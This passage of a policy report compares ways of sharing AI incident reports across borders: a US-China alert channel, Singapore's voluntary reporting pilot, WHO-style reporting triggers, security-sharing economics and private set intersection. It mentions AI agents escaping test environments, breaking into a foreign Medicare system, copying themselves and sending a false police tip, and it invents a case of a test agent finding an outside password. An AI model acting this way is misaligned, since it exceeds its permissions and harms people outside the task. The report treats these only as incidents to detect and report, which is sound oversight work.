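The people who negotiated the channel also negotiate tariffs. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). That mechanism gave the proposal powerful sponsors and regular meetings, which probably helped it become an agreement in a few days.

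It also ties a safety measure to a relationship that sometimes breaks down. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. The meeting went ahead, but a worse dispute could end the trade talks. If the alert channel depended on the same officials, it could stop working when a misunderstanding was most likely.

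A second route would reduce this risk. The two countries' armed forces have agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes this as separate from the AI channel. Officials would need to decide which line to use if an AI agent enters a military network. Otherwise, each office could expect the other to call, and the warning could go unsent. The simplest protection is to have technical staff at both ends test the line regularly, whatever is happening in the trade talks.

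Washington has also limited how far the arrangement may grow. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. That condition easily allows a direct line between two governments but would rule out an international body with powers over American developers.

### Singapore's voluntary pilot

Wong proposed the pilot on 28 October at a leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland. The pilot would give participants shared categories for incidents and a secure way to report them. It would also cover near misses, for which aviation's confidential reporting system is the obvious model.

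Wong has separately called for a global AI watchdog, a much more demanding idea. Governments would first have to decide what it could inspect and what would happen to a developer that refused. A voluntary pilot can begin with whoever is willing to take part, and a government that rejects any global authority over AI could join the pilot without contradicting itself.

The shared categories may be the most useful part. California, the EU and US federal agencies all define a reportable incident differently, so their existing reports would be hard to search or count if pooled. Participants in a pilot could test a short list of categories on real cases and change those that caused confusion, which is much easier than amending a law. They could then offer the tested list to national regulators.

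Near misses suit a voluntary pool because they have harmed nobody abroad. A government that reports a break-in at a foreign hospital has to deal with anger from the hospital's government, and perhaps with claims for compensation. A lab that reports an agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment has no foreign victim to answer to, although it still has to worry about its competitors and its own regulator.

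The weakness is that the scheme is voluntary, so the developers with the most experience of runaway agents, who are mostly American, would not have to contribute. If they didn't, the pool would mainly contain reports from companies and public bodies that use AI models, and would miss most failures that occur in developers' own tests.

Whoever runs the pool will also have to decide who may read a raw report. Removing a lab's name will often fail to hide which lab it was, for the same reasons that aviation's method is hard to copy. One solution is to let each supplier choose between giving a few analysts full access and giving all participants an edited version. If every supplier had to accept the same level of openness, the pool would probably receive only the least sensitive reports.

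### A line for emergencies and a pool for learning

| | US-China channel | Singapore's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To stop one incident from becoming a crisis | To learn from many incidents |
| Participants | Two governments | Those that volunteer |
| Typical record | A short warning | A report in a shared category, including near misses |
| Time within which it is useful | Hours | Weeks or months |
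| Who can hold a record back | The sending government | The supplier or the pool's operator |
| Main weakness | Distrust between the two governments | Too few reports from leading developers |

The Japanese lab whose agent escaped through a flaw in shared testing software would have no use for the US-China channel, because Japan is not a party to it and a contained escape is not an emergency. Singapore's pilot would suit the lab much better. Labs in other countries could learn about the flaw and fix it before an agent did any damage.

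Neither design fits the Medicare break-in well. Australia could not have received an alert through a channel between Washington and Beijing, and a pool built for learning might have circulated the report only after the news was public. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Sedensky that the US-China mechanism sets a precedent other countries may follow. But setting up a separate line between every pair of countries would take a lot of negotiation, and a shared list of contacts would serve most of the same purpose.

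The two designs could also share material. Once the emergency at the Chinese electricity company was over, the two governments could agree on an edited account and send it to the pool, so that other countries would learn how the agent got out without reading the original alert. Each government should be able to veto sharing the account, since neither will send frank warnings if the other can publish them.

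### Which incidents should cross a border?

Both plans need a rule for deciding what to send. Public health already has such a rule in the International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's (WHO) rules on outbreaks, which countries revised in 2005 after the SARS epidemic.

The regulations name four diseases that a country must always report to the WHO, even if there is only one case: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS, and human influenza caused by a new subtype. If a laboratory confirms that a farm worker has caught a new subtype of influenza from poultry, the country must notify the WHO even if the worker feels well. The country does not have to show that the virus has spread or killed anyone, because by the time that was clear it might be too late to contain it.

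For other events, health officials answer four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If two answers are yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. An official therefore doesn't need proof of serious harm to report an event that is unusual and likely to spread.

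An AI agreement could copy both parts. Its list of events to report in every case might include an agent that enters a computer system in another country without permission, and a model that copies itself to computers its developer does not control. A developer can identify either event from its logs, usually long before anyone knows how much damage it caused. The list should stay short, because every addition means more alerts for officials to read at night.

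The Medicare case shows how the four questions might work for events that are not on the list.

| Question, adapted for AI | Answer for the Medicare break-in |
|---|---|
| Was the harm serious? | Arguably not, since OpenAI found no evidence of access to medical records |
| Was the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes |
| Had it affected another country, or could it soon do so? | Yes |
| Could it lead other governments to restrict the model? | Possibly |

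Two clear yes answers would have been enough to require a report to Australia, although no domestic law required OpenAI to send one. The false tip that another model sent to the Philadelphia police was also unexpected, but it did little harm and stayed within one country, so it would not need an international alert. It might still be useful in a learning pool.

The adapted third question asks about the effects of a particular event. The WHO's original wording would work badly for AI, because people all over the world use the same few models and almost any fault in one could "spread". Many AI failures are also unexpected, at least the first time. The answers to both questions would nearly always be yes, so a test that required only two yes answers would send far too many reports abroad.

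Gomez and colleagues (2026) designed an eight-criterion test specifically for AI incidents. They applied it to ten incidents, escalating five, putting two on alert and discarding three. The alert category is useful because officials can prepare for an incident, or ask for more information, without yet raising an international alarm. The WHO's rule has no step between notifying and not notifying, though it lets countries consult the organisation about uncertain cases.

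The trial shows that the criteria can distinguish between incidents. It is weaker evidence that they put incidents in the right categories, because the same people designed and applied them, and the trial covered only ten incidents. Officials from several countries could score the same incidents separately and compare their answers, as the AI institutes did with their maths scores. Such an exercise could reveal whether the US would escalate a case that China would discard, before the two governments had to respond to a new incident.

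Even a clear trigger does not guarantee prompt reports. The WHO cannot fine a government that hides an outbreak, and a government that reports one may lose tourists and exports. The regulations partly address this by letting the WHO consider information from other sources and ask the country to verify it, with a first reply due within 24 hours. An AI agreement could give each participant the same right to ask for verification. A government that saw suspicious activity from a foreign lab's servers could then ask about it without waiting for the lab's country to decide the incident was serious.

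## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the main arrangements for sharing sensitive records. It leaves out the US-China alert channel and Singapore's reporting pilot, which were still too new in late 2026 to have a track record.

| Arrangement | Who holds the raw data | Who filters it | Who pays | What protects the supplier | Main failure or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
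| Interpol | National police bureaus, with copies in central databases | Interpol's staff for notices, the sender for direct messages | Member countries | The right to restrict who sees a record | Some political requests passed review |
| ASRS (aviation) | NASA, until it removes the names | NASA's analysts | The US government | Anonymity, and a waiver of penalties | Few reports of the danger near Washington |
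| FS-ISAC (banking) | Member firms | The center's analysts | Members | Anonymity, and a US liability law | The law lapsed twice |
| AIS (CISA's threat feed) | Participants | Participants, before they send | The US government | The same liability law | Most of the data disappeared when one agency left |
| MISP communities | Each member | The sender | Each member, for its own server | Limits on who receives a record | Senders cannot recall copies |
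| CVE (software flaws) | Numbering authorities | Numbering authorities | The US government | Little, since the records are public | Funding almost ran out |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Unknown to outsiders | Member companies | A private agreement | No public figures on how much members share |
| AI institutes | The institute and the developer | The institute that ran the test | Governments | An agreement with the developer | Different methods gave different scores |
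| Developers' own notices, 2026 | The developer | The developer | The developer | Nothing agreed in advance | Australia first heard of a breach after 83 days |

Several of these problems could occur with or without a central body. A government can send a political arrest request through Interpol's staff or directly to another country. The FAA already had radar data on the danger near Washington and did not act on it.

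It seems to matter more whether suppliers are reporting their own mistakes, and what they gain by doing so. Pilots and AI developers often have to describe their own failures, but only pilots can avoid a penalty by reporting them. This may help explain why pilots file thousands of reports a month, while OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about one breach. Aviation differs from AI in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

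### How many places hold the record

Every copy of a record gives an intruder another place to find it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose ten labs each hold a copy and each have a 2 per cent chance of a breach in any year, while a hub with better security has a 1 per cent chance. If breaches are independent, the chance that at least one lab is breached in a year is about 18 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a hub that holds the only copy.

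If all ten labs hold a record, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18 per cent a year. If only its owner and the hub hold it, the chance is 1 − (0.98 × 0.99), or about 3 per cent. The table also shows how much one breach would expose if each lab had produced 100 records.

| Who holds the full record | Yearly chance that it leaks | Records exposed by one breach |
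|---|---|---|
| The owner only | 2.0% | 100 |
| The owner and a hub | 3.0% | 1,000 at the hub, 100 at a lab |
| The owner and two other labs | 5.9% | 300 |
| All ten labs | 18.3% | 1,000 at any lab |
| A hub and all ten labs | 19.1% | 1,000 anywhere |

The hub's advantage comes entirely from keeping the full records to itself. If it forwards them to every lab, the risk is slightly higher than without a hub. If it sends edited warnings instead, those will still leak fairly often, so its staff have to remove anything that would help an attacker.

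A fairer comparison is between a hub and labs that share selectively. If each lab sends its records to two others, a record is about twice as likely to leak as it is with the hub, but no single breach exposes all 1,000 records. The hub is no longer safer for individual records if its own yearly risk of a breach exceeds about 4 per cent. That could happen, because a store containing every lab's secrets would attract more determined attackers than any one lab does.

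The calculation treats breaches as independent, which they often aren't. If all ten labs run the same sharing software, one flaw could let an attacker into all of them. If the labs were always breached together, the chance of a leak would fall from 18 per cent to 2 per cent, but the attacker would then get everything. But an intruder who finds a partner's password in one lab's files can use it to enter that partner's systems, which makes wide sharing riskier than the table suggests.

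Joining an exchange may also change a member's own risk. The Fox School of Business' *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?* reports that joining cut the likelihood of a breach by 35 per cent in a study of more than 3,000 American hospitals from 2010 to 2015. Members adopted more security software, and the benefit was greater in states with security laws for exchanges. In an early draft of the study, under the same title, Zhang, Pang and Wattal (2019) had reasoned that hospitals in an exchange might attract more intruders and lack sufficient incentive to invest in security.

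A similar improvement among the ten labs would lower each lab's risk from 2 to 1.3 per cent, and would lower the risk to a record they all hold from 18 to about 12 per cent. Hospitals exchange patient files rather than accounts of their own failures, so the figure may not apply to AI. Still, the figure is a good reason to make members meet a security standard before they join.

A hub can also expose a record by giving it to the wrong party. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes a dispute from January 2003, when the security company NGSS cut ties with CERT, a reporting center sponsored by the US government. NGSS claimed that CERT had passed details of software flaws to third parties, including potential competitors. Because this kind of disclosure requires no break-in, the calculation leaves it out.

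### Four things an exchange can lose

An exchange can stop working because it loses its data store, its funding, its legal protection or its largest contributor. The remedies differ, and only the loss of the data store mainly affects hubs.

Members notice the loss of a central store immediately if they have no copies of their own. Backup sites solve this but give intruders more targets. With the figures above, keeping the hub's files at three sites instead of one raises the yearly risk to a record from 3.0 to 4.9 per cent. An emergency contact list and tested direct links would let members warn each other while the hub was down, and would add almost nothing to that risk.

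Loss of funding usually takes longer to cause damage. CVE's numbering authorities could have used their reserved numbers, and the ISAC for state and local governments kept operating after its federal money ended. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, June 2026) reported a plan to write CISA's responsibility for CVE into the annual defence bill. The amendment would make an abrupt withdrawal less likely, though Congress could still cut the programme's budget.

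If the law that protects sharing expires, every member loses that protection on the same day, even if the exchange is still funded and running. A peer network is no safer than a hub in this respect, since two companies exchanging a warning directly may rely on the same law. An AI exchange could reduce the risk by writing confidentiality and limits on use into its members' contracts. These would remain in force after the law expired, but they could not protect members from lawsuits by outsiders.

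The loss of a large contributor is easy to overlook because the exchange keeps working. CISA's feed stayed online after losing most of its data. Having many members does not protect an exchange from such a loss. Bouwman and colleagues found that the COVID-19 coalition, despite its many members, mostly collected data from existing industry sources. Changing from a hub to direct links would not help, because the records would still be missing. An exchange can at least measure and publish the share of its reports that comes from its largest supplier.

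### Capture with and without a vote

Governments have the most ways to capture a shared body. They can submit improper requests, as some do at Interpol, or try to place an official in a senior post. The host government can also use its courts to obtain files. Publishing the number of requests refused from each country would not reveal a secret court order.

A hub's staff may be lenient with its main funder even if the funder never asks. Outsiders would struggle to prove this, because the only evidence would be the absence of a warning. If each funder could provide at most 20 per cent of the budget, the hub would need at least five funders and could lose any one of them without closing.

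Members who run their own exchange can control what outsiders learn from it. American accident investigators need the board's approval for each request they make to ASIAS, the airlines' data pool, and the Frontier Model Forum has not published its sharing agreement. Such rules may be necessary to persuade companies to contribute, but they are easier to defend if someone independent can review refusals.

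Peer networks can exclude parties without anybody deciding to. Suppose ten AI labs each send warnings to the three labs they find most useful. The six largest labs may choose one another, and the four smaller ones may also choose large labs, hoping for something in return. All 30 links then lead to the six largest labs, and the four smaller ones receive no warnings.

No lab has broken a rule in this example, and there is no refusal to appeal. A hub could exclude the same four labs, but it would normally need membership criteria or a vote, which the labs could challenge. The smaller labs could set up links among themselves, but they would still lack the warnings from the companies with the most advanced models.

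### When it pays to share

Economists have studied why companies withhold security information even when they would all benefit from sharing it. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) presents the best-known model, in which two firms each decide how much to spend on security. If a firm shares what it has learned, part of its spending also protects the other firm.

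In the model, firm 1 chooses its spending, *x*<sub>1</sub>, to minimise

*P*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *θ*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>) × *L* + *x*<sub>1</sub>

where *P* is the chance of a breach, *L* is the loss it would cause, *x*<sub>2</sub> is the other firm's spending, and *θ*<sub>2</sub> is the proportion of its security knowledge that the other firm shares, from 0 to 1. The firm is therefore adding its expected loss to its security bill and looking for the lowest total.

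Suppose each firm would spend $10 million without sharing, and that a dollar's worth of shared knowledge is as useful as a dollar of the firm's own spending. If both share half of what they know, each can spend $6.7 million, receive $3.3 million worth of knowledge from the other, and be as safe as before. The table shows what happens if one firm stops sharing. Both firms have the same level of security in every case.

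| | Firm 2 shares half | Firm 2 shares nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 shares half | Each spends $6.7 million | Firm 1 spends $10 million, firm 2 spends $5 million |
| Firm 1 shares nothing | Firm 1 spends $5 million, firm 2 spends $10 million | Each spends $10 million |

A firm that withholds its knowledge while the other shares saves another $1.7 million, because the other firm, no longer receiving help, has to spend more on security and therefore has more to share. This is free riding, which means benefiting from others' contributions without contributing. Gordon and colleagues conclude that, without some further incentive, both firms will share nothing and lose the whole benefit. In this example, a firm whose partner already withholds everything neither gains nor loses by sharing, so even a small cost, such as an hour of a lawyer's time, would stop it from sharing.

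Forcing firms to share would lower their costs, but each would still spend too little on security because it would ignore the benefit to the other. Sharing can even leave a firm slightly less secure. In one of the paper's examples, a firm that receives outside help cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 units, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185 to 0.194 per cent. The firm is still better off, because it saves more than it expects to lose. With AI, much of the harm may fall on people outside the company, so that trade-off would be bad for the public.

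The proposed remedy is to charge each member for the losses the other suffers, and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected if everyone behaved ideally. Each member would then have a reason to protect the other. But whoever runs the scheme would have to measure every loss and know how spending affects each member's risk. No AI hub could do that with current data, so simpler incentives, such as lower fees for members that report, are more realistic.

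Gordon and colleagues also assume that a breach at one firm doesn't affect the other's profits. They acknowledge that a firm would have another reason to withhold information if it gained customers when its rival had a breach. Gal-Or and Ghose include this competition in their model, in which two firms selling similar products first choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set their prices.

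In this model, sharing can drive a firm's customers away if the reports leak, but it can also increase demand for both firms' products by making customers more confident in them. When a rival's product becomes more attractive, the rival can charge more, which lets the first firm raise its own price too. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore find that firms share more when their products are close substitutes, and that larger firms share more because they have more sales that benefit.

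This is encouraging for AI, since the leading labs are large and sell similar products. However, the result holds only if sharing increases customers' confidence in the firm that receives the information. If sharing reduced demand, the firms in the model would share nothing. Hospitals might trust all AI agents more if they knew that developers warned each other about failures, or trust them less after learning how often they fail. Which happens could depend on whether customers also hear about the repairs.

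Gal-Or and Ghose also find that firms have less reason to share information that lowers a rival's cost for each sale. A developer's monitoring costs rise as customers use its agents more, so a rival that learns of a cheaper monitoring method can lower its prices. AI labs might therefore share a one-off repair more willingly than a technique that makes every agent cheaper to run.

Gal-Or and Ghose's model also suggests that if one firm commits to sharing before its rival decides, both share more. But even firms that cooperate to maximise their joint profits share less than would be best for society, because they ignore part of the benefit to customers. An exchange run by AI companies could therefore work as its members intended and still share too little. The model also assumes that firms report truthfully. Gal-Or and Ghose warn that cooperation would be less beneficial if firms used it to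 fix prices.

### What later evidence adds

According to a literature review in *Duopoly insurers' incentives for data quality under a mandatory cyber data sharing* (2023), later models have usually reached conclusions similar to those of Gordon and colleagues. *Rethinking FS-ISAC* (2013) argues that the membership rules of many exchanges could lead to free riding or no sharing, and proposes combining membership with insurance. Agreement among models is weak evidence if they share assumptions, so studies of actual members are more useful.

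A 2002 survey cited by Gordon and colleagues found that about 48 per cent of respondents told nobody outside their company after a security incident, and fewer than 10 per cent told an ISAC. This fits the prediction that firms will withhold information, but it doesn't show that free riding was the reason, because embarrassment or fear of lawsuits could produce the same figures.

Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues (2019) looked more closely at motives in *To share or not to share*. They surveyed the 424 members of Switzerland's national ISAC, all senior security managers, and 262 replied. Members who expected help in return said they shared more often and commented more on others' reports. Those who found sharing laborious did less of both. Members who hoped to improve their reputation were no more active than the rest.

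These answers do not prove what caused what. A person who shares a lot may receive more help and so come to expect it. The members had also passed background checks and could meet face to face, both of which would be harder for competing AI labs in different countries. Still, the findings suggest that a hub should keep its forms short and send something useful back to each supplier, such as a note on whether anyone else has seen the same fault. They also help explain how a peer network could leave out small labs, which have less to offer in return.

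Rewards inside a company may also affect sharing. *Experiments in Information Sharing* (2013) describes a game in which people competing for a prize do best by sharing nothing, while people rewarded for the group's success do best by sharing. A safety team that is paid for finding more flaws than competitors do may likewise keep its findings to itself.

There is also evidence that sharing, when it happens, can prevent harm. Lawfare introduced a paper that collects examples from several sectors in which organisations avoided damage because of information they had received. Such examples can help a security manager justify sharing to a sceptical employer. Because they were chosen as successes, they do not show how often a warning arrives too late or makes no difference.

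### One near miss in three designs

An invented example shows how the designs differ in practice. On Monday morning, a lab in Seoul discovers that an agent under test found a working password for an outside server. The testing software had copied the password into a file that the agent could read, but the test ended before the agent used it.

Labs in Boston, Paris, Toronto and São Paulo use the same software. The Seoul lab has regular contact only with Boston and Paris. A month earlier, the Boston lab had a similar near miss, which it blamed on its own settings. The São Paulo lab plans to run the same kind of test on Tuesday.

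In the hub design, the hub takes two days to check a report before warning anyone. In the mixed design, Seoul sends a short warning directly to its two partners and a full report to the hub. The hub immediately passes the short warning on to everyone else, labeled as unconfirmed and without Seoul's name.

| Who learns | Hub | Peer network | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hub's staff | The full report on Monday | There is no hub | The full report on Monday |
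| Boston and Paris | An edited warning on Wednesday, without Seoul's name | A warning and part of the log from Seoul on Monday | Seoul's short warning on Monday, the hub's findings on Wednesday |
| Toronto and São Paulo | The same edited warning on Wednesday | Nothing, unless Boston or Paris passes it on | The unconfirmed warning on Monday, the hub's findings on Wednesday |
| The software's maker | A confirmed fault on Wednesday | Whatever one of the labs chooses to tell it | An unconfirmed fault on Monday, confirmation on Wednesday |

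With the hub or the peer network, the São Paulo lab probably runs its test on Tuesday without a warning, and its agent may log in to the outside server. If it does, what was a near miss in Seoul becomes an incident in Brazil. With the mixed design, the lab can postpone the test or check the file first.

Most of that speed comes from the hub sending a warning before checking it, which a hub could also do without direct links. The links let Boston and Paris ask Seoul questions straight away, and they still work if the hub is down. They also weaken Seoul's anonymity. After the hub sends Toronto the warning without Seoul's name, somebody in Boston can easily reveal where it came from.

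Acting on unconfirmed warnings can waste time. If the password turned out to be a harmless decoy that Seoul's own engineers had planted, four labs might lose a day's work. After several such mistakes, they would start ignoring the warnings. The hub should therefore send a correction to everyone who received the original warning, and count how many early warnings prove wrong.

No design can recover Boston's near miss if Boston never wrote it down. The hub can connect it to the one in Seoul only if Boston reported it. If Boston did, the hub's staff have two independent cases and good reason to suspect the software. In the peer network, Boston may recognise the problem as soon as it reads Seoul's message, but Toronto and São Paulo would not know there had been two cases.

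### Finding a match without showing the lists

Private set intersection is a cryptographic method for finding the entries two lists share without revealing the rest. In an example from *Private Set Intersection* (2019), one party's list contains a, b, c and d, and the other's contains a, c, e, f, g and h. The method reveals that both contain a and c, but not the other entries.

AI labs could use it to compare lists of software versions involved in near misses, or of outside servers that their agents contacted without permission. They could also start with a more cautious version, described in *Privacy-Friendly Collaboration for Cyber Threat Mitigation* (2014), that reveals only how many entries two lists have in common. Two labs that found 30 shared entries would know that a fuller exchange was worth negotiating, while two that found none could skip the negotiation.

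A version for larger groups reveals an entry only if a minimum number of members have it. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) presents one for spotting internet addresses that attack several institutions. An address that has contacted many universities is more suspicious than one that has contacted a single university, which may belong to an ordinary visitor.

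The method is easiest to follow with a minimum of two:

1. The members agree on a secret key and keep it from the coordinator.
2. Each member uses the key to turn every entry on its list into a number, which serves as the slope of a straight line through zero. The same entry always produces the same slope.
3. Each member has its own position, such as 1, 2 or 3. It sends the coordinator the height of each line at that position.
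4. The coordinator draws lines between points from different members. If a line passes through zero, the two members have the same entry.

For example, suppose a server address gives a slope of 7. Member 1 sends 7 and member 2 sends 14, and the line through their points passes through zero. Member 3 has a different address with a slope of 5, so it sends 15. The line through member 1's and member 3's points misses zero, so the coordinator finds no match. The real system uses much larger numbers and a special form of arithmetic, which make accidental matches extremely unlikely. When the minimum is three or more members, it uses curves instead of straight lines.

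The coordinator learns which members have a matching entry but not what the entry is. It notifies those members, who can find the entry on their own lists. This is safe only if the coordinator does not obtain the key from a member. Arpaci and colleagues offer a slower version for groups without a trusted neutral party.

A test of the method used real network records from Canadian research and education institutions. With 33 institutions and up to 144,045 addresses from each, the method took 170 seconds, while the best earlier method would have needed days. The programme that supplied the records has 106 participating institutions, which currently send their logs to a central body in readable form. Some hubs therefore collect far more than they need for simple comparisons.

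The method cannot stop a member from lying about its list. A lab could add software it has never used to find out whether its competitors have had trouble with it. Requiring at least three matches makes this harder, because two other members must have the entry before the lab learns anything. The requirement also hides faults that only one or two labs have noticed, and with so few leading developers, those may include the most important faults.

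Written accounts are a bigger problem, because ordinary private set intersection finds only exact matches. The Seoul lab might write that its agent "read a credential from the test log", while the Boston lab might write that its model "found a password in an output file". A person would see the similarity at once, but the method would treat them as different entries. It could link them if both labs had also recorded the software's name and version in the same format.

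Researchers are developing "fuzzy" versions of private set intersection (PSI) that find similar but not identical entries. *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) represents each entry as a point, given by a list of numbers, and looks for points within a chosen distance of each other. This suits fingerprints and locations, which are already measurements. The paper's tests used up to 64 numbers per point, while software that turns the meaning of a text into numbers commonly uses hundreds or more.

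When each entry is described by many numbers, the method also requires the entries on each member's own list to be well separated on every one of those numbers. A lab's incident reports would often break that rule, because the same fault tends to produce several similar reports. *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026) adds that choosing the right distance for real data is hard, and that nobody has established how much accuracy drops when entries are closer together than the method allows.

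Even if a perfect match showed that three labs had trouble with the same testing software, they still wouldn't know why their agents looked for passwords, or whether a repair in one lab would work in another. Somebody has to read the accounts side by side, and the labs have to decide whom they trust to do it.
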